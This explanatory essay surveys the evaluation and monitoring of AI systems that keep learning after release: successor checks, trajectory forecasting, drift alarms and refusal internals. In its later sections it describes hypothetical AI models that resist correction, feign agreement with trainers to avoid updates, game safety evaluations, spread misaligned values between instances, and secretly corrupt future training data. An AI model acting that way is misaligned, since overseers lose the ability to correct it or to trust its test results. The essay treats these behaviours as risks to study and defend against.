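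The guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. A logical inductor could assign probability zero to everything on its 23rd day, or be wrong about everything for any fixed number of days, and still satisfy the definition. A developer who makes 1,750 updates a year would therefore learn nothing from the definition about the first ten years. The theorem also concerns a single algorithm that reasons about mathematics for longer, whereas the next version of a language model differs from the current one because of what its users typed, and its goals may have changed along with its beliefs.

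Using probabilities doesn't remove the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the Löbian obstacle is vulnerable to the paradox in almost the same form.

In the most recent theoretical work, *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one version of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They sketch a proof that an agent which picks the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know how its later self will decide, but not what it will do.

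The assumptions are demanding. Each self-modification can change only one later response and can't force further modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They expect even better theorems to need some restriction, because an agent never observes the result of an infinite chain of self-modifications and so can't learn from experience whether it was a good idea. Their definition of trust also covers an agent with terrible goals that is content to keep them, so a theorem of this kind can only preserve good goals that the agent already has.

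### What remains when the checks are empirical

The Löbian obstacle doesn't show that stepwise checking is impossible for today's systems, because nobody proposes to verify neural networks by having one prove theorems about the next. An old model can collect evidence about a new one by reading its answers, testing it with hostile prompts and examining its internal activity, and Löb's theorem places no limit on that. The theorem also doesn't prevent a person or an unrelated model from concluding, from outside a system, that it reasons well.

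Fallenstein and Soares anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but expect self-improving systems to use something like it when they need very high confidence about a later version's code. They also point out that the argument about the button requires sufficient trust in the successor's reasoning but no proofs.

A language model checking its successor can approve it because of what the check found, or because the successor seems to make the same judgments the checker would and will presumably deal with any remaining problems. The second kind of approval adds no evidence. A developer can guard against it by requiring each check to be complete on the day it is made and setting a deadline for anything postponed.

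Checkers that judge alike make the same mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of bad updates. If their misses were independent, two checkers would both miss only 1%. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that every version inherits, all of them miss the same 5% of bad updates. Two checkers together then miss about 5.3%, and a hundred still miss 5%. Testing has the same limit when some unsafe updates pass every test. The shared fraction may be large among versions descended from one another. Adding a checker from a different developer, or one that can examine the successor's internals as well as its answers, would probably reduce the shared misses more than adding another descendant.

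Researchers can measure how well an earlier version catches faults in a changed copy. They would train several hundred copies of one model, plant a fault in some, give the others harmless training, and ask the original to identify the faulty ones. If it caught all of 300 faulty copies, they could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. They would also need to count false alarms, because at 1,750 updates a year, a 1% false alarm rate would mean people had to investigate about 17 fault-free updates.

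To test the chain, the researchers would let each approved copy audit the next for many generations while the frozen original audited the same copies. If the updated auditors began to approve faults that the original still caught, they would be getting worse at judging even though every copy had passed its audit. The experiment would reveal less about deception, because the researchers plant the faults, and a copy with a planted fault may not be trying to hide it. A model that became deceptive through its own experience would have a reason to hide the deception, and a checker that had learned from the same experience might have the same reason.

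## Forecasting and monitoring a system while it changes

Tests, distance checks and inspections by an earlier version all examine one version at a time. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead study a system's trajectory, meaning how its behaviour changes as it learns from a particular series of experiences. In one of their examples, a medical assistant learns from sympathetic conversations and loses its ability to reason about patients' privacy. Perhaps no single conversation would look like the cause, but an evaluator who knew how such assistants tend to develop could intervene early.

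They accept that testing after every step works for systems that learn a series of well-defined tasks, as in older research on online learning. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of tasks to test, which adds to the work of testing a separate copy for each user. A shared model such as Cursor's Composer takes much less work to test.

### Learning histories in a sandbox

Two systems are hard to compare by their billions of weights or thousands of notes, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe each system by a behavioural profile. The profile covers capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses). It leaves out the particular facts a system has stored and the tools it can use, so two copies with the same profile can pose different risks if only one has memorised a password.

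Before release, evaluators would run many copies of the system in parallel through long artificial histories in a "trajectory elicitation sandbox". Some histories would follow a script, including scripted attacks. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would choose its own next step. The feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning to measure the profile.

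The histories would show which profiles the system can reach and how often ordinary use leads to a bad one. The number of tests depends on the number of histories, so 300 histories with ten tests each take 3,000 tests whether the product has a thousand users or a million. But if all 300 end well, the developer can only be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such histories end badly, which would still allow almost 10,000 bad copies among a million users. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million histories, all ending well. A sandbox of realistic size can find common problems but can't rule out rare ones, and even this assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones.

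The same histories can train a predictive monitor. Each provides examples of a state, the experiences that followed it, and the profile that evaluators later measured. The monitor might estimate the chance that a copy's refusal rate will drop below 90% within the next fifty sessions. It should include the uncertainty in its estimates and flag copies that are becoming harder to predict or whose inputs look like an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this forecasting more important for defending against attackers than the general map of reachable profiles.

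One working example covers learning within a single context. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian model to predict how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, changes as examples accumulate in its context. The change followed an S-shaped curve, with little effect at first and then a rapid switch, so a monitor that extended the early trend in a straight line would miss the switch. The Bayesian model also predicted the effects of steering (adjusting the network's internal activity) at strengths they had not used to fit it. This is encouraging, but the test used a long run of examples that all pointed the same way, whereas a live assistant gets mixed evidence over months.

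*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) gives a system a long sequence of related problems, sometimes changes the environment partway through, and rewards the system for improving with experience. A safety version could use the same kind of sequence but also measure how the system had changed in other ways.

### When small differences grow

A monitor can only forecast if similar states develop in similar ways. Many systems violate this even though they follow simple rules. The logistic map, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) uses as an example, repeatedly applies a single formula. With one common setting it is

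$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n).$$

If one copy starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, after ten steps they are at 0.0434 and 0.0430, and a forecast for one would work well for the other. After twenty steps they are at 0.942 and 0.033, too far apart for that.

The average rate at which small differences grow is called the Lyapunov exponent, written $\lambda$. If a difference $\delta_0$ grows to $\delta_0 e^{\lambda n}$ after $n$ updates, and forecasts become useless once the difference reaches $\Delta$, then they are useful for about

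$$n = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

updates. Suppose differences in a learning assistant double every five updates, and evaluators can measure its state to within one part in a thousand. A difference of that size takes ten doublings to become as large as the state itself, so the forecast lasts about 50 updates. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends it only to about 100. Weather forecasters have this problem too, although they know the governing equations well.

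Pacchiardi and colleagues think such behaviour is plausible at all three levels of continual learning. The evidence from language models concerns text generation within one context. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared pairs of nearly identical runs of models that reason step by step. The distance between the two runs' internal states shrank while both chose the same tokens, but the runs diverged quickly once a single token differed. Because text is made of discrete tokens, the experiment couldn't give a reliable overall value for the Lyapunov exponent. Even a reliable value would not rule out much faster growth of a particular difference, because the exponent is an average over infinite time.

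Chance limits how accurate a forecast can be. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, a single-author preprint, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and grouped the endings into clusters of similar text. Even without interference, two runs of the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. If the possible endings have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, two runs agree with probability $\sum p_i^2$, which is about 0.65 here. The best single guess is right with probability $\max p_i$, which can't exceed $\sqrt{0.65}$. So even a perfect forecaster who saw only the prompt would name the correct ending at most about 81% of the time. A monitor can instead forecast the probability of each ending, but the developer then has to decide how large a probability of trouble justifies stepping in.

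### Several stable endings

A system can also be predictable from every starting point evaluators test and still be able to settle into states they never see. An attractor is a state, or group of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby. If a system has several attractors, its starting point and experience determine which one it reaches.

Suppose an assistant decides how to treat each borderline request by reading three random notes about how it treated earlier ones and following the majority, and that the notes from each round of requests replace those from the round before. If a share $x$ of its notes record refusals, it refuses with probability $3x^2 - 2x^3$.

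| Rounds completed | Notes recording refusals, first copy | Notes recording refusals, second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 28% | 72% |
| 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Suppose a developer releases the assistant with refusals making up 90% of its notes. In a sandbox test with ordinary users, that share will rise to 97% after one round and nearly 100% after two, so every history will look reassuring. But if an attacker lowers the share to 40%, the assistant will refuse almost nothing six rounds later, even if the attacker does nothing more. If only one real user in 1,000 has experiences that push a copy below 50%, a sandbox of 300 histories has a 74% chance of containing no such case, while a million users will produce about 1,000.

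Long conversations between models show something similar. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a style and content characteristic of that model, even when the researchers removed the debating roles or repeated the run. The distance from a model's endings to the nearest other model's endings was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's report that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk, drifted towards gratitude and then near-wordless symbols in at least 90% of conversations.

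These studies measured how similar texts were, so a stable ending is not necessarily harmful. They still give anyone building a sandbox reason for caution, because simulated users are usually language models. If the simulated user helps determine where a conversation ends up, evaluators may be measuring the simulator's tendencies.

Some outcomes are also easier to enter than to leave. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), runs from the same starting state reached either a correct answer or an invented one, depending on a single random choice of word. Corrupting one step led to the invented answer in 87.5% of cases, and runs that reached it tended to stay there. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) found that older open models can get stuck repeating themselves, and that the repetition becomes harder to escape the longer it lasts. Adding randomness,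 or deleting the text back to where the loop began, removed exact loops but did not produce more coherent text than the best fixed setting. Farid attributes the difficulty of escaping to the accumulated context. If a monitor detects a problem only after many steps, undoing it may therefore require discarding a lot of history.

### One bad history and many good ones

One pair of histories that start almost alike and end far apart is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, and one history that ends in another attractor is enough to show that the attractor exists. Showing that neither exists requires a claim about every state the system could reach. Good histories in a sandbox, however many there are, can't rule out a rare bad ending. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that attackers make this worse, since they can deliberately search for inputs that lead to a bad ending, and the damage can outlast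 the attack.

No number of refusals proves that a frozen model has no weakness, so trajectory evaluation shouldn't have to meet a standard that ordinary evaluation fails. But a test of a frozen model takes seconds and samples directly from what users do, while each sample from a learning system is an entire history. A sandbox that simulates three months also doesn't show what happens in the fourth. Evaluators will therefore have fewer samples, and each will cover only part of what they want to know.

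Pacchiardi and colleagues treat how often these obstacles arise as an empirical question, and they do not conclude that forecasting is hopeless. They want evaluators to look for the obstacles in current systems and developers to design learning methods that avoid them.

Their first suggestion, contractive updates, could replace the search for bad histories with a proof. An update rule $U$ is contractive if, whenever two states $z$ and $z'$ undergo the same experience $e$,

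$$\lVert U(z,e) - U(z',e)\rVert \le c\,\lVert z - z'\rVert \quad\text{for some fixed } c < 1.$$

With $c = 0.9$, any difference between two copies shrinks to under 1% of its original size after 44 shared updates. Errors in measuring the starting state therefore fade, as does the influence of any single malicious experience. Two copies given the same experiences converge to the same state, even if they started out different.

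However, real copies don't get the same experiences. If two copies answer differently, their users will respond differently, and this can undo the contraction. Suppose a difference of one unit in the state leads users to supply inputs that add $k$ units of new difference. The combined factor is then $c + k$, so with $c = 0.9$ the guarantee disappears once $k$ reaches 0.1. A system that forgets all its experiences at this rate also forgets what its user taught it, and an attacker who keeps supplying inputs doesn't need any of them to have a lasting effect. Contraction also doesn't ensure that the state the copies converge to is safe.

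Kaplanski's experiments give some evidence that forgetting helps a system recover. When the model could see only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs ended outside their original cluster after 400 tokens of distracting text were inserted. When it could see the whole history, about 50% did, and inserting 1,500 tokens raised that to between 75% and 80%. The experiments used one small model and measured topics rather than safety.

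The other suggestions limit how far the system changes before somebody intervenes. Under gated adaptation, it may not accumulate experience beyond the horizon over which forecasts are reliable. If that horizon is 50 updates, as in the earlier example, a developer might allow 40 and then test the copy thoroughly or return it to a known state. A circuit-breaker pauses learning or rolls it back when the monitor's confidence drops too low. These measures depend on the developer knowing the horizon or the monitor detecting that it has become unreliable, and an attacker will aim for cases the monitor misses. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest choosing the system's own drives carefully. Curiosity leads a system into more varied situations and makes it harder to predict, while a drive to avoid surprise makes it steadier but may settle it into an attractor that is hard to leave. They acknowledge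 that all these measures are voluntary.

### An alarm that stays valid at every moment

After release, developers can also watch for damage as it happens. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* for image classifiers that adjust their own weights as they process new, unlabelled pictures. These adjustments help when the pictures change, for example because a camera produces more noise, but some classifiers end up assigning every picture to the same class without any outward warning.

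An ordinary statistical test isn't suitable for continuous monitoring. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of being wrong when calculated once. If a developer recalculates it after every batch and acts on the first bad result, a false alarm will almost certainly happen eventually. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, one for each moment, constructed so that all of them hold at once with a chosen probability. If $\bar R_t$ is the average error rate since release and $L_t$ is the lower bound at time $t$, then

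$$P\big(\bar R_t \ge L_t \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The developer can check it as often as they like and stop at any time. The concern is the same as with an error budget for a series of approvals, except that the error to limit here is a false alarm.

The alarm sounds when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the original model's error rate before release and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the developer will tolerate. Schirmer and colleagues tolerated five percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm. They calculated $U_0$ from 1,000 labelled pictures, which by their formula adds about six points of uncertainty. If the original model got 20% of those pictures wrong, the alarm would therefore sound only once the lower bound passed about 31%.

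Because $\bar R_t$ averages over all batches since release, a long good record delays the alarm. If a model's error rate is 20% for 900 batches and then jumps to 60%, the average takes about 345 more batches to pass 31%, before allowing for any statistical margin. If the jump comes after 9,000 good batches, it takes ten times as long. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest that a weaker guarantee on false alarms could shorten it. For a system meant to run for years, a developer would probably also want to restart the average at intervals and divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

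### Doing without labels

The monitor also has to work when nobody knows which answers are right. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty as a substitute. A classifier gives each class a probability, and if its highest probability is below a threshold, the prediction counts as uncertain. The error rate can be written exactly as

$$P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{uncertain}) - P(\text{uncertain but right}) + P(\text{confident but wrong}).$$

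Without labels the developer can observe only the first term. For the second, they use the share of uncertain but correct answers on the labelled pictures. Leaving out the third can only lower the estimate, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge P(\text{uncertain}) - P_0(\text{uncertain but right}),$$

provided that uncertain but correct answers haven't increased by more than the current share of confident errors. If 8% of answers were uncertain but right on the labelled pictures, and the model is now uncertain about 45%, it is getting at least 37% wrong.

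Adaptation changes how confident a model is, and one common adaptation method deliberately makes it more confident. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run every adapted version on the same labelled pictures and set a new threshold. Their method worked almost as well with 100 labelled pictures as with 1,000, with a slight delay when conditions worsened gradually.

The researchers tested several adaptation methods on three collections of images. With severe artificial noise, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every method. It also sounded when a model that predicted gender from school portraits made too many mistakes on portraits from later years. It did not sound on ordinary pictures, or on satellite images where errors rose but stayed within the limit. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused with a very high learning rate, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own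 outputs. Uncertainty did not work well for methods that adapt only the final layer, so the researchers had to use another measure. The condition behind the bound held in nearly all cases after a short warm-up, but checking it requires labels, which the method is meant to work without.

### Harms that are rare and seldom labelled

The alarm rule would work for a language model with little change. It assumes only that the measure of harm has a fixed range and that the inputs are independent of one another, not that the system updates itself or its inputs shift in a particular way. Successive conversations with one user are not independent, but a developer could sample one conversation per user.

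Rare harms are hard to detect. Suppose one response in 100,000 is seriously harmful. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations a day will find about one case every hundred days. To have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer would need to review about 1.6 million conversations, even for a single test on a fixed date. At a minute each, that is a year's work for about 13 people. If the copies learn separately, an average over all of them can also hide a failing copy. If one copy in 1,000 fails completely, the overall rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

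The model's uncertainty is no substitute here, because a model can be confident in a harmful answer. An automated grader that flags suspicious responses seems a more natural choice, but its false flag rate must stay almost constant. Suppose one response in 100,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. If users' habits change and that rate rises to 1.01%, the extra flags will be ten times as numerous as the harmful responses. A developer can have people check the flagged responses, but this finds only the harmful ones that the grader flags.

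A developer can avoid the need for labels by testing every new version on a fixed set of harmful requests, for which the right answers are known, and applying the alarm to the refusal rate. This would catch the slow decline described earlier, in which the refusal rate falls by half a point a night. After about twenty nights, the average drop since release would reach five points and the actual drop would reach ten. However, the refusal rate on these requests does not measure the harm users encounter.

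The idea of recalibrating after every update also applies to the automated monitors that developers already use to read a model's outputs or written reasoning. Developers set these monitors up using the released checkpoint. As the system changes, Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such a monitor to raise false alarms about things the system has since learned to do properly, and to miss new kinds of failure.

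### Whether refusal survives an update

Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who also worked on the trajectory paper, describes how refusals could weaken without any attack. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), he imagines a coding assistant whose weights change with user feedback. Some users object to its refusals because they really are security professionals. The assistant learns that people who object usually have legitimate reasons, and after thousands of conversations it gives in more easily.

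Barez proposes several requirements for models that keep learning after release. Drift bounds would set a measurable limit on how far a deployed model could move from the version that evaluators tested, and exceeding that limit would trigger a new evaluation. Developers would keep detailed logs of what the model learned so that people could trace a change in behaviour to its source. The network's design would separate stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from parts that learn. Regulators would monitor the model continuously instead of approving it once. Barez does not describe any of these as fully developed.

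A log is easy to keep and helps after an incident, but it can't reverse an incident caused by a change to the weights. A developer can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. A drift bound is useful only if its measure of distance is related to safety. The certified balls described earlier measure distance in the weights, which has no known connection to safety in a large language model except over tiny steps. A bound on changes in behaviour would be easier to interpret, but the developer would again have to rely on tests.

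Barez's more original proposal is to check whether the mechanisms that produce refusals are still present inside the model. An inspector would examine the fifty or so internal features that implement refusal instead of sampling from an enormous range of possible prompts. The check might take little enough compute to run on every batch of updates, and it might detect decay in these mechanisms before any behaviour changed. Barez calls this differential interpretability and says mature methods for it don't yet exist.

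Some researchers already compare the internals of successive models, and most of them use a refusal direction. They record a network's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. Earlier work on 13 open models found that removing this direction from the network's activity almost eliminated refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the direction while three models learned to follow new instructions. The direction turned steadily in all three, most of all early in training.

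Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that a large turn in the refusal direction does not always mean a loss of safety. They trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in succession and compared two ways of protecting refusals. One mixed in examples of good refusals and good answers. The other penalised any departure from the original model's outputs on those examples. On Mistral, the examples turned the refusal direction further but cut the success rate of harmful requests by 51.1 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for the other method. An inspector who watched only the direction would therefore have preferred the less safe model. That model was more useful, however, because training on the examples raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53.4 points. On Llama, after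 training on the examples, most refusals survived even when the researchers removed the direction, so its presence or absence was little guide to whether the model would refuse.

A single direction may be too crude a measure of refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) studies three mechanisms that might explain why further training weakens refusal. In one, the model's activity on harmful requests moves away from the region associated with refusal. In another, the region itself changes shape. An inspector who keeps measuring against the old region can see the activity move but may misread a change of shape, so the study estimates the region again after further training.

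The search for the mechanism is unreliable. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) looked for refusal circuits, small parts of a network that can produce refusals without the rest. It found circuits containing less than 1% of the parameters, and disabling them raised the success rate of harmful requests from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. When the circuit in Llama-3-8B was tracked through the early stages of safety training, the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% over 20 checkpoints. This overlap is hard to use as a measure of drift, because each search began from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. Repeated searches of one checkpoint from scratch found circuits that overlapped by only 26%. An inspector who repeated the search after an update could therefore find a largely different circuit even if the update had changed nothing. The network also seems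 to contain several circuits that can each produce refusals, so the model may still refuse when one is damaged, and an intact circuit may not be the one the model uses.

Some internal structures last through training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions representing character traits, extracted early in pretraining, could still steer the finished model. This makes it possible in principle to compare versions of a model, but it doesn't show that the finished model uses the directions in the same way.

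For now, a change in a model's internals is a reasonable trigger for more testing, since a false alarm uses only some computer time. It isn't good enough evidence to replace a test or approve an update. These studies also all look at refusal or character traits. Researchers have a rough idea of what to look for when a model refuses because they can prompt a refusal at will, which nobody can do for a hidden goal.

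### When tests become training data

A system that learns from its interactions may also learn from its tests, so testing it more often creates a problem that frozen models don't have. Barez warns that a model could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and answer them more carefully than it answers ordinary users.

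Tests can make up most of the learning data on a subject even when they are a tiny share of the total. Suppose that between updates users send a million requests, and evaluators send 1,000 about a dangerous subject. If one user request in 100,000 concerns that subject, users supply only ten examples, and about 99% of the system's examples on the subject come from tests. The system may learn to refuse requests phrased the way evaluators phrase them without handling users' requests any more safely.

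Some infrastructure deliberately feeds evaluations into training. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and evaluating continual-learning agents, records every call an agent makes to its model, "turning evaluation runs into training data". This is a sensible way to improve an agent's work. But if a developer also trained the agent on recordings of its safety tests, they could no longer tell from a rising score whether it had become safer or more familiar with the tests.

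To keep tests from changing the system, evaluators can copy its whole state, test the copy with learning switched off, and then delete the copy and its records. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a sandbox that suspends learning during measurements. To study how a system learns from attacks, evaluators have to leave learning on and run the complete history on a copy that never returns to service. An outside evaluator who tests the live product through its ordinary interface can't do any of this alone. The developer has to provide copies of the state that users actually have, which may include users' private notes.

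Information about a test can still reach the model after the copy is deleted. A system that searches the web may find a published description of the test. A developer who keeps adjusting the update rule until the tests come out well also passes information from the tests to the model, even without showing it any questions. Fresh questions that the evaluators keep private help with both problems, as they do when a developer approves versions one at a time.

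## The case for restricting open-ended learning after release

Developers can test new versions, limit how far an update can change a model, have an earlier version inspect the new one, or forecast how it will change. These methods all let a system keep learning and then check for problems, and they work badly against a change that nobody can read and that may not show up in tests. Some researchers therefore want developers to restrict how released systems learn, and to keep the least restricted ones away from the public.

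The fullest version of this view is in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of six posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, covers the risks. It expresses the hope that AI companies won't give the general public agents that can change without limit in ways nobody can read, and says the field should favour kinds of continual learning that people can interpret and control, but it does not call for a ban.

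### Bounded and legible updates

An agent's updates are unbounded if they can take it arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators tested before release. They are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and inscrutable if they can't. Boundedness and legibility are matters of degree, and neither depends only on whether the agent learns in text or in weights. Researchers may learn to interpret some weight updates, and a memory store can hold recordings of a network's internal activity that people can't read.

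| | People can read the updates | People can't read the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A notes file with a size limit, which the developer clears every month | A small set of extra weights that learns for a week and then returns to its starting values |
| Unbounded | A text store that grows without limit and includes the agent's own instructions | Nightly changes to all the weights, with no return to the original |

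A limit on how much a model can change after release keeps earlier tests informative, because the system stays fairly close to the one that evaluators examined. If people can read what the model learns, they have a chance to notice a change of goals before the model acts on it. Without either safeguard, a developer can't find the change in a file or simply delete the memories that caused it. The risk is greater if many instances (separately running copies of a model) share one memory that people can't read.

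The sequence describes three ways such an agent's goals could change after release, and each undermines a different part of the stepwise argument.

### When the job does the training

Before release, developers can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. But a strong continual learner might do most of its learning after release, when the goal is to do well at whatever job somebody gives it. The sequence compares this with how people change at work. People rewarded for billable hours may become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. In one experiment the sequence cites, researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student do homework without obvious signs of AI authorship.

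Researchers have also found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it misbehave generally, which they call emergent misalignment. Jobs that last for weeks may reward an agent for planning further ahead, which would weaken its myopia. Hubinger suggested that inspectors might check for myopia because it rules out deception.

This route undermines the inductive step through the data. An update rule could preserve good behaviour on every task its developers chose and still fail when the reward is a sales commission. The step now has to hold for anything a job might reward, which the developer can't list in advance. Experiments have begun to measure this kind of erosion of good behaviour in weights and in memory. Approving each version probably handles this route best of the three, because habits learned from many similar rewards should usually show up in the agent's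 ordinary behaviour.

### Goals that change through reflection

In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes an agent that comes to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. People sometimes do this, as when someone with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian and starts to treat most other moral rules as ways to maximise welfare. Ngo considers this process the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give it a reason to take power. The process could also produce good values, such as concern for animal suffering. But an agent whose only principle was to end suffering might conclude that it should kill everyone who could suffer.

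The sequence predicts that continual learners will reflect on their goals because reflection is useful. An agent working on a long project has to ask whether each subgoal is worth pursuing, and may come to ask the same about its instructions. It is more likely to do so when its goals conflict, or when it meets a situation where nobody has worked out what people would want. A discovery could also change a concept its values depend on. For example, an agent that cared about conscious beings might decide that consciousness doesn't exist, and would then have to work out what it still valued. An agent with lasting memory can keep these conclusions after the chat ends.

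Stepwise verification relies on small updates producing small changes that an inspector can understand. But when a model reflects on its own rules, a small update can have a large effect. Suppose a bank's assistant follows two rules, to obey the bank and to protect customers from harm. When the rules conflict, it adds a line to its memory: "The reason to obey the bank is that this usually protects customers." It will behave as before on almost every request, but it may now disobey whenever it thinks an instruction is harmful, including an instruction to accept a correction. If the rules conflict in one request in 10,000, a test of 3,500 random requests has about a 70% chance of containing no such case.

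The other checks don't help much either. A gate that measures changes to the weights would detect none. An earlier version of the assistant has the same two rules, so it might accept the argument and approve. Every step could work as designed, and the assistant could still become unacceptable. To rule this out, researchers would have to verify how the first checkpoint will resolve conflicts it has never encountered.

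Whether this will happen is uncertain. The sequence's fifth post, *Perspectives on continual learning*, reports a survey of AI safety researchers in which eight of nine expected continual learners built on language models to reflect on their goals. Only three of seven expected reflection to cause significant goal drift in the first such agents able to do most paid work. The post describes the survey as fairly low-effort, and with so few respondents it mainly shows that specialists disagree. One respondent thought an agent with conflicting goals would have more reason to change them than an agent with a single unified goal.

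Developers may also want models to reflect on their values. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company is trying to create, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after careful reflection, and asks to hear about any disagreement. Forbidding reflection would rule out this way of making a model's values sturdier. The sequence instead favors steering reflection by having models do their extended reasoning and store their memories in natural language, so that a monitor can spot a worrying conclusion early.

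### Values that spread between instances

Agents that learn on the job will probably share what they learn, because having every instance discover the same thing separately is wasteful. Some coding agents already read a common instruction file while working on one task. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, by Alex Mallen, examines the danger that misaligned values could spread between instances. Most values give an instance no particular reason to influence other instances, but an instance with a value that concerns long-term influence can advance it by getting later instances to adopt it. Such values are therefore especially likely to spread, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

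In Mallen's example, a model sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It occasionally leaves a note about this in a memory that people can't read, and the note makes later instances more inclined to act on the same concern. Eventually the concern could grow strong enough to motivate the model to secretly corrupt the training data of future models.

A rare note can become common if it is copied even slightly more often than others. Suppose a shared store is rewritten once a day, and notes containing instructions to preserve them are copied 10% more often than other notes. If one note in 10,000 initially contains such instructions, an audit of 100 random notes has about a 1% chance of finding one. After 97 days, these notes make up about half the store.

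This route undermines two assumptions: that researchers can check copies separately, which already fails when branches rejoin, and that a rare fault will stay rare. Testing before release is also difficult because, as Mallen points out, evaluators might build an artificial memory as large as a real one but probably couldn't reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes survive. The three routes could also combine, according to the sequence. A badly designed job might teach an agent a bad goal that it pursues only in some situations, reflection might make that goal general, and a shared memory might then pass it on.

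Critics can reasonably ask why a model would become power-seeking after release if it didn't in training. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a commenter argues that this is unlikely because the selection of text memories is weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. The commenter expects faults that developers have already seen, such as sloppy work or cheating on tasks, to spread first. The commenter also thinks it is very hard to find any text that would turn a current model into a schemer while its weights stay fixed. Selecting for patience is also slow, since a process that judged memories by their effects six months later would get only two rounds a year.

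Mallen replies that work after release has lasting consequences, while a training exercise usually affects nothing beyond itself. A model partway through a real project has an obvious reason to avoid updates that would stop it from finishing the project its own way, so it might pretend to agree with its trainers. He accepts that good results in training lower this risk, but not enough to make it smaller than the risk of scheming that begins in training. He also calls the spread of misaligned values speculative, because nobody has seen a clear example.

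In the closest thing to an example, the spread depended on people. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites reports of chatbot personas that persuaded users to bring them back in other chats and to post text online that would help other people do the same. Those models had no shared memory. The reports show that a persona can spread when people help it, but they give little evidence of how fast one would spread without that help.

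### Losing the last move

Safety training and testing have usually come near the end of a model's development, so no later training could undo them. The sequence calls this the last-mover advantage. When a model keeps learning after release, the last changes come from its users and its work, and a safety measure that was sufficient at release may not stay sufficient.

A model's refusals depend on how it classifies requests. Samuel Knoche points out in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* that learning may change what the model classifies as deception or harm. The model could then keep its rule against helping with harmful acts but stop applying it to requests it no longer classifies as harmful.

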